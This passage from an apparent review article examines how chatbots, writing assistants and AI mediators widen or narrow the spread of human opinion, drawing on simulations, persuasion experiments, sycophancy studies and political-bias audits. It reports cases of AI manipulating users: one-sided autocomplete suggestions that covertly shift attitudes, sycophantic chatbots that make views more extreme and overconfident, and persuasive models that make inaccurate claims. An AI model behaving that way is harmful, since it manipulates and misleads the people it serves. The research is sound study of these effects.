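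When the two opinions were at least 0.30 apart, between 5% and 24% of responses moved away from the peer. Dhayalkar calls this active repulsion, but a model's own lean can also cause this movement. For example, if an agent at 0.5 hears a peer at 0.2, with α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the peer pulls it down by 0.03 and the lean pulls it up by 0.12. The agent ends at 0.59, further from the peer even though the peer attracted it. The lean cannot explain every case, because between 4% and 38% of all responses left the range in the direction opposite to the model's drift without a peer.

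A rule can also predict single steps reasonably well but get the outcome wrong. When 12 agents played by a small Qwen model discussed a false claim, they gradually rejected it, while plain averaging predicted that they would stay near their starting average. Small errors in each exchange add up if they are always in the same direction. This may be why a bounded-confidence rule can describe one round well but not be the best description of a whole discussion.

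Nasim and Fay compared a bounded-confidence population with a population of language-model agents on the same networks. Two campaigns, one for a claim and one against it, had equal budgets and could send their messages early, steadily or late. In the bounded-confidence population, both did best by sending late, because the last messages had the most influence. With language-model agents, the campaign for the claim did best when its schedule differed from its opponent's, and the opponent did best when the schedules matched. No pair of schedules was stable, because one campaign could always do better by switching.

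Studies disagree about the role of the network. In Dhayalkar's simulations of 10,000 agents, which replaced the language models with response rules fitted to them, network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) varied how often agents had contact with others who shared their starting opinion, and found that the effect depended on the model. Their 100 agents discussed whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced, with half strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing at first. Llama 3.2 agents moved quickly towards agreement when most contacts were across the divide, and slowly when most were within their own group. Gemma 3 agents stayed split half and half on every network unless the prompt also told them what their neighbours thought.

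### Comparison with human groups

The most direct test of the method is to run the same discussion with people and with agents that imitate them. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected discussions from 697 groups of four Americans on 107 topics. Each participant privately rated a statement from 1 to 6, chatted with the other three one at a time, and rated it again. Each matching agent received its participant's demographic details, initial rating and written reasons.

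Groups of agents converged more than groups of people did. In the groups set aside for testing, the standard deviation of private ratings fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents simulated with Llama 3.1 8B. For public posts, it fell by 0.08 and 0.18, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Human annotators who scored a sample of 20 groups also found more convergence among the agents.

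The excess seems to come from agents responding too strongly to their partners. In one case, a participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout, but the agent imitating that person said it had changed its mind and moved from the lowest rating to the highest.

Chuang and colleagues then trained the model further on human discussions. Public convergence fell to 0.11, still above the human level, while private convergence fell to 0.06, below the human level. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on the model's training and on whether researchers measure public or private opinion, so no single correction factor can convert simulated convergence into an estimate of human convergence. The test also covers only half an hour of conversation among strangers, whereas a chatbot might affect a population over months.

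### What the simulations can show about people

A language model's lean can completely hide the effect of an AI system. Suppose a model that leans towards 0.5 is used to simulate the six people who start between 0 and 1 with a threshold of 0.2, and each person gives that lean a weight of 0.1. All six end at 0.5 with or without a moderate chatbot at 0.5, so the chatbot has no measured effect on the final spread. Without the lean, the same chatbot would leave the six further apart if they applied the threshold to it, and would unite them if they did not.

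The figures from Grisold and Schneider have this weakness, since language models also played the people in their comparison groups. The effect of 0.211 points describes how three models respond to a prompt containing a user's profile, so it is not an estimate of how far a personalised assistant would move human users.

Simulations are more useful for finding mechanisms that equations leave out, such as an assistant adapting its arguments to a user's religion. They are also a cheap way to check whether a planned measure detects changes in spread before recruiting human participants. A result deserves more attention if it appears with several models and still holds when compared with runs without discussion.

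Grisold and Schneider present their findings as seven hypotheses. One is that an assistant has more influence in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups of people to discuss a question with or without an assistant, and recording every member's opinion to calculate the change in spread as well as in the average.

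## Experiments on people exposed to AI-generated content

Experiments on people avoid the distortion that a language model's own leanings cause in simulations. Researchers randomly assign participants to talk to a chatbot, write with an AI assistant or do something unrelated, and then compare the groups' opinions. The last group provides a no-AI baseline, at least for the length of the session. Most of these researchers wanted to know whether AI can persuade people, so their main result is the average shift in opinion. That average can be the same whether the range of opinions narrows, widens or stays unchanged.

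### What an average shift leaves open

Let x be a person's opinion before contact with the AI and y the opinion afterwards. Three simple patterns have different effects on the standard deviation σ:

$$\text{pull:}\quad y = x+\lambda(s-x), \qquad \sigma_y=(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_x$$
$$\text{uniform shift:}\quad y = x+c, \qquad \sigma_y=\sigma_x$$
$$\text{push:}\quad y = m+(1+\kappa)(x-m), \qquad \sigma_y=(1+\kappa)\,\sigma_x$$

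In a pull, everyone moves the same fraction λ of the way to the AI's position s. In a uniform shift, everyone moves by the same amount c. In a push, everyone moves away from the middle of the scale, m, in proportion to their distance from it.

Most of the experiments use a scale from 0 to 100. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people, whose opinions started with an average of about 50 and a standard deviation of about 25. A population with half its members at 25 and half at 75 has the same average and standard deviation, and the table shows how it would respond.

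| Response | Final opinions | Average shift | Final standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves a fifth of the way to 100 | 40, 80 | +10 | 20 |
| Everyone moves up by 10 | 35, 85 | +10 | 25 |
| Half of each group moves up by 20, the rest stay | 25, 45, 75, 95 | +10 | 26.9 |
| Everyone moves 10 away from 50 | 15, 85 | 0 | 35 |

The last row shows the largest effect on the spread of views, but a researcher who compared only averages would conclude that the AI had no influence.

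Real responses mix these patterns. If Δ = y − x is each person's change, the following identity covers every case:

$$\sigma_y^2 = \sigma_x^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,\Delta) + \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

The covariance between starting opinion and change in opinion is negative when people who start low on the scale move up more than people who start high, which narrows the spread of opinion. The variance of the changes is never negative, so differences in response that are unrelated to starting opinion widen the spread. If people are randomly assigned to groups with and without AI, researchers can simply compare the groups' final standard deviations.

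### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for it. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Across the conditions, agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at first.

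The difference between these two figures suggests a pull. Suppose half the participants disagreed at first. The other half must then have moved by only 3.6 points to give an average of 9.4. If the two halves started at 25 and 75, they would end at 40.2 and 78.6, and the standard deviation would fall from 25 to 19.2. Unequal responses within each half could cancel this narrowing, but only if individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 16 points around their half's average. That is large compared with the shifts, though not impossible, since some people in such experiments move a long way and others not at all.

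*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. In the first two of its four studies, conversations with AI shifted people's views 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The corresponding figures were 4.7 points for crowd workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote, which averaged 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

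People at the 25th percentile of initial agreement moved 8.7 points further with AI than with a human persuader, while those at the 75th percentile moved 3.7 points further. If AI replaced human campaigners who were already making the same case, the relevant baseline would be human persuasion rather than no persuasion. Relative to that baseline, AI would bring the two groups five points closer together.

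Convergence of this kind doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the truth. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders made things up. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. They estimated that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

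AI persuasion also narrows opinion less reliably when people talk to systems that argue for opposite sides, and it can widen the spread of views in a population that starts out fairly united. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the population talks to a chatbot that argues for 100, the other half talks to one that argues for 0, and everyone moves a fifth of the way toward their chatbot's position. If opinions start with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, the average stays the same and the standard deviation falls to 22.4, compared with 20 if everyone had talked to the same chatbot. If the standard deviation starts at 15, it rises to 15.6.

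### Whether influence falls with distance

In both sets of persuasion experiments, the people furthest from the AI's position either moved most or showed the largest increase in persuasion when AI replaced human persuaders. If people had a confidence threshold for chatbots, those furthest away would move least. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who had opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

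Part of this is arithmetic, because someone who already agrees at 95 can rise by only five points. The shift therefore needs to be compared with the distance available. In the example with halves at 25 and 75, the people who disagreed covered about 20% of the 75 points between them and full agreement, and those who agreed covered about 14% of their 25 points. Neither figure is close to the zero shift that a confidence threshold implies for people with distant positions. The conversion rate is weaker evidence, because a person who moves from 48 to 52 counts as a convert despite starting close to the other side.

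A much smaller experiment points the same way. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of 27 people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 9 of 27 after talking to one that reinforced their view and 9 of 29 after talking to a balanced one. The difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, but the difference between the disagreeing and reinforcing chatbots was not.

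Averages for people who agree and people who disagree could still hide a minority with narrow thresholds. To detect one, researchers would need the average shift and the share of people who did not move at all, at each starting opinion, in both the AI and control groups. The control group is needed because people with extreme first answers tend to give milder second ones anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues have published the materials for their 2025 experiments, including code, so other researchers may be able to calculate these figures, and the final standard deviations, without recruiting new participants.

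The experiments also remove one kind of filter, people's choice of whether to hear a view far from their own. Participants had agreed to take part in a paid study and had to send the chatbot at least two messages, whatever they thought of its position, whereas outside a study they could close the window. The results therefore show that arguments for views far from their own can move people who hear them, as an unfiltered source does, but not that people would choose to hear them.

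### Writing suggestions

An assistant that completes sentences reaches people who have not asked for an argument. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports the two experiments with one-sided assistants mentioned in the first section. Dolan (2026) describes how they worked in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of the tests, and some only read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

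People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. That is almost an eighth of the scale's range, more than the average shift of 9.4 points out of 100 in the 2025 chatbot experiments. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of the assistant's users who accepted none of its words, so suggestions can influence people even when they reject them.

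The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier. The attitudes of people who wrote with the assistant moved in the direction of its bias, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

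Both a pull and a uniform shift would produce this result. "Converged towards the AI's position" describes the direction of the average, which would be the same if supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved by the same amount and stayed just as far apart. Data from the second experiment could distinguish the two patterns if each participant's change were regressed on their earlier answer. A slope of zero would indicate a uniform shift, and a slope of −0.2, relative to the control group, would mean that people moved a fifth of the way to the assistant's position. For the first experiment, comparing the final standard deviations of the aided and unaided writers' opinions would be enough.

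### Agreeable assistants

Persuasive chatbots and biased writing tools take the same side with everyone, but many assistants adapt to the user. An AI system that adapts can push opinions apart even when everyone moves towards the position it argues for. In the earlier example of people at 25 and 75, suppose each person moves a tenth of the way towards the position their chatbot argues for. If the chatbot argues for the end of the scale on the user's own side, people end at 22.5 and 77.5, and the standard deviation rises from 25 to 27.5. If it argues for the middle position with everyone, the standard deviation falls to 22.5. If it argues for the mirror image of each user's opinion, which is 75 for people at 25 and 25 for people at 75, the standard deviation falls to 20.

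Steve Rathje and colleagues tested agreeable and disagreeable chatbots in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* ("sycophantic" means excessively agreeable). Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, instructed to question it, or given no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics, and the third used models from three companies.

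Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and those with the disagreeable ones did the opposite. One-sided facts accounted for the increase in extremity, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. An assistant that flatters its users but gives them facts from both sides might therefore do little to widen the range of opinions.

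Extremity is not the same as spread. If extremity is measured by the squared distance from the middle of the scale, the two are related by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-m)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\bar x-m)^2$$

When everyone is on the same side, opinions can become more extreme without moving apart. If everyone in a group moves from 70 to 75, the group is five points further from the middle but still in complete agreement. When people are evenly divided between two sides, more extreme opinions also mean a wider spread. The researchers recruited similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so on topics like gun control their results more likely reflect a wider spread. These results are the clearest experimental evidence of opinions being pushed apart, and the standard deviation in each condition would confirm the wider spread.

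Participants also preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. If people choose their assistants on this basis, those whom a disagreeable chatbot could draw towards the middle will rarely talk to one.

Agreeable AI has similar effects on private quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with an agreeable model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. An earlier version of the paper (2025) offers a possible reason: the agreeable model's responses referred less often to the other person and their point of view. Cheng and colleagues did not study positions on a public question,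 but if both parties to a quarrel consult such a model, each may come away surer of being right.

A chatbot that starts out opposed to the user may also shift toward the user's view. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) had some of its 266 participants debate a chatbot and others only read fixed statements, and it tracked the opinions of both the participants and the chatbot. People in the standard version of the debate changed their opinion by 0.12 points more on average than the readers did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the average distance between person and chatbot fell from 3.46 to 1.71 points, mostly because the chatbot moved. Models in which the AI source holds a fixed position would predict too much influence on the user here.

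### Experiments that measured the spread

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured the standard deviation of views directly in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans about 65 policy proposals, on subjects from tax to chatbot design. Three quarters of the participants then discussed their topic with one of six language models, which had no instructions to persuade, and the rest talked to the same models about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

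After these conversations, the standard deviation had risen by 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the general policy questions and by 0.10 for the questions about AI, or about 1% of the scale. The rise was statistically significant, but its difference from the change in the travel group, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of AI, was not (p = 0.07). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI widens the range of views, and better evidence that it does not pull them strongly toward a common position. If everyone had moved a fifth of the way to such a position, a standard deviation of 2.5 would have dropped by 0.5.

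Hewitt and colleagues suggest that agreeable models may explain the rise, though they did not test this. Differences in how people responded could explain it just as well. On the general policy questions, people changed their answers by 0.94 points on average, counting moves in either direction. If opinions started with a standard deviation of 2.5, their average did not move, and the changes were unrelated to starting opinions, the standard deviation would have risen to at least 2.67. That increase of at least 0.17 is larger than the 0.11 rise, so agreeable models are not needed to explain it. Breaking down the changes by starting opinion would separate the explanations, because agreeable models should move people at 3 down and people at 7 up.

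Human discussion of the same 65 proposals had a different effect. The proposals came from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, questions experts and debates in small groups. Those polls had reduced the standard deviation by 0.13 and the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. The chatbots moved average opinion on the proposals in broadly the same directions as the polls but left the partisan gap practically unchanged, at +0.03. This comparison is not randomised, since the polls took place between 2019 and 2023 with different people and far more preparation. Still, it fits what the models would predict, because poll participants hear each other while each chatbot user talks alone.

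*Just the Facts* (2026), which examines how dialogues with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, reports a much larger increase. In its first study, average belief fell after the standard version of the dialogue, but the standard deviation rose from 15.6 to 24.6. The standard deviation would have fallen if everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards disbelief.

The entry rule probably accounts for some of the increase in standard deviation. Only people whose belief was in the upper half of the scale could take part, but they could give any answer at the end, so even random changes would have spread their answers out. The rest of the increase presumably reflects some people giving up the theory while others kept it. The second study included a control group that talked about an unrelated subject, and the increase in that group would show how much the entry rule contributes.

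Views can also spread out among believers while narrowing across the whole population. Suppose believers make up half of a population, and their average falls from 75 to 60 while their standard deviation rises from 15.6 to 24.6. If the other half stays at an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of the whole population falls from 30.5 to 27.4, because the averages of the two halves are closer together. Experiments that recruit only one side of a question therefore can't measure the effect on the population's range of views. For a question of fact like this one, though, the average distance from the truth matters more, and it fell.

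### AI as a mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the Habermas Machine, a system that mediates between people rather than promoting a position. It was built from language models at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group, usually five people, each wrote down their opinion privately. The system drafted group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward those likely to win broad support. Members ranked and criticised the statements, and the system revised them. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain.

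Tessler and colleagues measured division with a group agreement index, the difference between the percentages of members on the two sides of a question. A group split four to one scores 60. The index rose by about eight points after mediation, and in one set of groups, the share in which all members took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

The index counts how many people are on each side of neutral and ignores how far from neutral they are. For example, five people might rate a statement 3, 5, 5, 5 and 5 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. If the first person moves to 5 and one of the others moves to 7, the index rises from 60 to 100, but the standard deviation stays at 0.8. The published result therefore shows that people ended up on the same side more often, and a narrower spread is likely but not certain.

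In the comparison group, another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change. In an averaging model, seeing other people's opinions brings people closer together unless every difference exceeds the threshold. The index records only which side people take, so it may have missed small movements. But a mediated statement may also have an effect that a number in a model cannot, because it can present a position that members had not considered and could accept. Human mediators seemed to produce similar convergence when their statements were preferred to the machine's, so the mediation process may matter more than the AI.

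The Habermas Machine resembles the oracle that reports a population's average opinion. Measured by the text, 96% of its statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. Minority views had a weight of 29% in its first drafts, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 36% in the revised versions. Still, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A mediator can thus narrow opinion towards the majority's view even when its statements give the minority extra weight.

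Each group can reach consensus while the population as a whole stays divided. Suppose two groups of equal size each have half their members at 30 and half at 70. If one group settles at 30 and the other at 70, the population's standard deviation stays at 20. Tessler and colleagues examined whether opinion moved in the same direction across groups in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who represented the British population. They found some evidence that it did on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but opinion on Brexit did not move.

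*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that few researchers have evaluated such systems. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested AI at an earlier stage, when people reflected on a policy before discussing it with others. Some of them reflected with an AI guide. Discussion reduced the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group after all three kinds of preparation, but it did so most after AI-guided reflection. The guide did not appear to steer people, since the change in average opinion was no different from that in the other two conditions.

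That measure starts between the reflection and the discussion, so it leaves out any effect the reflection had on the range. If the AI guide had first driven opinions apart, the groups would have had more room to converge. Comparing the final ranges in the three conditions would settle this. If the result holds, none of the three patterns covers it, because the AI changes how people respond to each other.

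### Effects on whom people listen to

Other experiments suggest that AI can change people's openness as well as their opinions. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had American adults talk about politics with a chatbot in two experiments with 1,035 participants. When the chatbot practised active listening, people's feelings towards political opponents improved more, and they became more willing to talk to humans or AIs who disagreed with them. In a bounded-confidence model, this greater willingness would be a wider threshold, which would affect opinions only in later conversations that the experiments did not observe. The agreeable chatbots that made people more certain may narrow the threshold.

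A chatbot's effect on people also depends on what they believe about it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade 2,144 Americans of most economists' view on an economic question where they disagreed with it. ChatGPT was less successful when the researchers had first warned participants that its training data favoured the opposing party. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them also reduced its effect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment with 1,983 American adults, polarisation fell when a chatbot took a stance that people wouldn't expect from its apparent party.

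These results differ from those for writing assistants, where warnings failed. One possible reason is that people in a conversation know which statements come from the AI and can discount them, whereas essay writers have turned the AI's suggestions into their own argument.

Whether a chatbot widens or narrows the spread of views can depend on which party's supporters trust it. Suppose a population is split evenly between positions 25 and 75, and a chatbot argues for 100. Anyone who trusts it moves a fifth of the way there. If only the people at 75 trust it, they move to 80 and the standard deviation rises from 25 to 27.5. If only the people at 25 trust it, they move to 40 and the standard deviation falls to 17.5. The first case produces the same data as a confidence threshold, even though people are responding to the chatbot's party rather than to how far its position is from theirs. To tell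 the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary the chatbot's apparent party and its position independently.

### How long the effects last

These shifts mostly fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If a pull had narrowed the standard deviation from 25 to 20 and everyone retained 14% of their shift, the standard deviation would rise back to 24.3.

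Regular use could sustain a larger effect than a single conversation. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each moves them a fifth of the way from their current opinion to the AI's position, and 40% of their total displacement from their original opinion remains by the next conversation. Eventually, they would be 12% of the way from their original opinion to the AI's position just before each conversation and 29% just after it. If everyone in a population did this, the standard deviation of their opinions would be between 17.6 and 22.1, instead of 25. The single-conversation experiments don't show whether a tenth conversation moves people as much as the first.

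Both the Friedkin-Johnsen model and a bounded-confidence model predict the fading seen in these experiments. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people remain attached to their first opinions and drift back once an outside influence stops. In a bounded-confidence model, friends and colleagues who have not talked to the chatbot pull the participant back, as long as their opinions are within the participant's threshold. The two models make different predictions for a whole community that uses the same system and then stops. The persuasion experiments cannot test this difference because they randomised individuals, not communities.

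## Audits and field observations of deployed systems

Most of the experiments on chatbots lasted minutes, and researchers decided what participants would discuss. Researchers can study systems in public use through audits, in which they send a system many prompts and examine its answers, or through field studies, in which they examine what its users write or believe. Audits are more common, partly because they need no participants, but they measure only what a system produces.

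### How varied the answers are

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, audited 27 language models released between late 2022 and 2025. They inserted 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, into 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses. A language model then split the responses, three sentences at a time, into 70 million separate claims. A second program grouped claims that implied each other, so different wordings of one fact counted once.

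For each topic, Wright and colleagues calculated the effective number of claims as the exponential of the entropy, the same formula used for the effective number of positions in a population. Rare claims complicate this count because larger samples always contain more of them, and finding them takes a larger sample for a varied model than for a repetitive one. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how completely each sample represented a model's output, and reduced the more complete samples to match the least complete one.

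For comparison, Wright and colleagues applied the same procedure to the top 40 Google results for each topic. The web pages contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic on average, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. GPT-5 was therefore 15.7% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) wrongly gives this shortfall as 18.7%, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues treat the gap as a minimum because their sample of web pages was less complete than their samples from the models.

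Most models fell much further short. The average was about 940 claims when models answered from memory and about 1,600 when they could use retrieved web pages. Large models gave less varied answers than small ones. Variety generally increased with each new generation, except in the Qwen family, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains. This contradicts the idea that chatbots' answers are becoming steadily more uniform, at least up to 2025.

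A high score can partly reflect mistakes, because an invented claim adds as much variety as an obscure true one. Such mistakes may explain part of the small models' advantage. Wright and colleagues recommend considering factual accuracy alongside variety.

The audit also pools answers that different users would receive separately. Suppose ten claims support ten positions spaced evenly from 0.05 to 0.95. One chatbot lists all ten in every answer, and another gives each user a single claim at random. Both have an effective number of 10. If everyone starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards the average of what they read, the first chatbot changes nobody's opinion, while the second raises the standard deviation of opinions from 0 to 0.057. Pooling search results causes the same problem, since few people read 40 pages on a topic.

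Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of the eight countries, the models' English answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and the reverse was not true for any country. If people in those five countries relied on such answers, the whole distribution of their opinions could shift without narrowing.

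### What AI companies score as political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
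- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when several are legitimate;
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason.

The worst bias scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was greatest after emotionally charged questions, particularly liberal ones. The test excludes web search, which can change the sources and arguments a user sees.

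Amplification matters most for the spread of opinion, given the experiments with agreeable chatbots, and OpenAI lists it among the three most common faults.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use show signs of political bias. The total includes responses on non-political topics such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

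Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposing sides. A grading model checks whether the tested model's two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. It separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

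The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's model graded its own answers as well as its competitors'. GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness verdicts 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. The choice of grader mattered most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked.

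Later Claude models have scored about as well or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

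A chatbot can score perfectly for even-handedness and still widen or narrow the range of opinion. If it writes an equally forceful essay for whichever side a user requests, and people mostly request arguments for their own view, it will tend to push them apart. A chatbot that gives everyone the same balanced summary can score just as well while drawing them together. The share of answers that acknowledge opposing views is more informative about this effect. It was 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5.

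A model can also do well on these tests and still change the apparent stance of posts it edits. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) summarise this bias in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*.

### Political lean in independent tests

Journalists and outside researchers have mostly asked which political side a model favours. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test based on questions from academic researchers. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok, which its owner markets as having conservative views, also cited left-leaning arguments more often on average.

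Four months later, Grok looked strongly conservative in a different test. The research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which it said does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

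The two tests do not necessarily conflict. Arguing about policy is different from recommending candidates, and the model versions may have differed. Grok also searched the web in the second test, citing the social network X in 41% of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. A modeller therefore cannot represent Grok as an AI source with one fixed position on all political questions.

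Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republican and Democratic users perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers. That perception could weaken the models' influence on conservatives, just as warnings of bias weakened ChatGPT's influence in the experiment on economic questions.

### The lock-in hypothesis

None of these audits observed users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a loop in which chatbots learn users' beliefs, repeat them back and then learn the reinforced beliefs. They call the result lock-in when a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge. Their study combines a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

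In the mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone receives a new noisy measurement each round. The people report their beliefs to the AI system, which combines them and reports the result back. Each person treats this report as independent evidence, although it includes what that person told the system earlier.

The model tracks how certain everyone is. Certainty here means precision, the reciprocal of the variance of a person's estimate. If h is a person's certainty, a is the AI system's and p is the certainty justified by one's own measurements, then

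$$a(t+1)=p(t+1)+(N-1)\lambda_1 h(t), \qquad h(t+1)=p(t+1)+\lambda_2 a(t)$$

Here λ₁ is the AI system's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI system. When a belief passes from people to the AI system and back, its certainty is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is above 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially while genuine evidence grows at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything people measure later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges on the truth if the factor is at most 1 and has no chance of doing so if it is higher.

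With 100 people and both trust values at 0.1, each trip around the loop multiplies the certainty of old evidence by exactly 1. With both values at 0.12, the factor is 1.44, so ten trips multiply the certainty by about 38. With a million people, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would raise the factor above 1, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each contributor less as a group grows.

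People end up agreeing whatever the trust factor is, but it determines whether they agree on something true or something false. Below the critical value, everyone's evidence leads them to the correct answer, while above it the AI system's report dominates everyone's belief. Because the AI system is an unfiltered source, this model, like the averaging oracle, offers no independent evidence that AI narrows opinion.

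The simulation used 100 GPT-4.1 Nano agents in place of people. Their starting views came from Reddit and covered four topics, including population decline and American campaign finance. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", run on the same model, that summarised all their views. After 200 rounds the agents' views had gathered near 0.1 or 0.9 on each topic.

On one topic, the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents' average opinion started close to 0.5 but ended around 0.9, a shift that averaging alone cannot explain. The authority may have favoured one side in its summaries, or the language model's own lean may have moved the agents, as it did in other simulated populations.

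### What the ChatGPT records show

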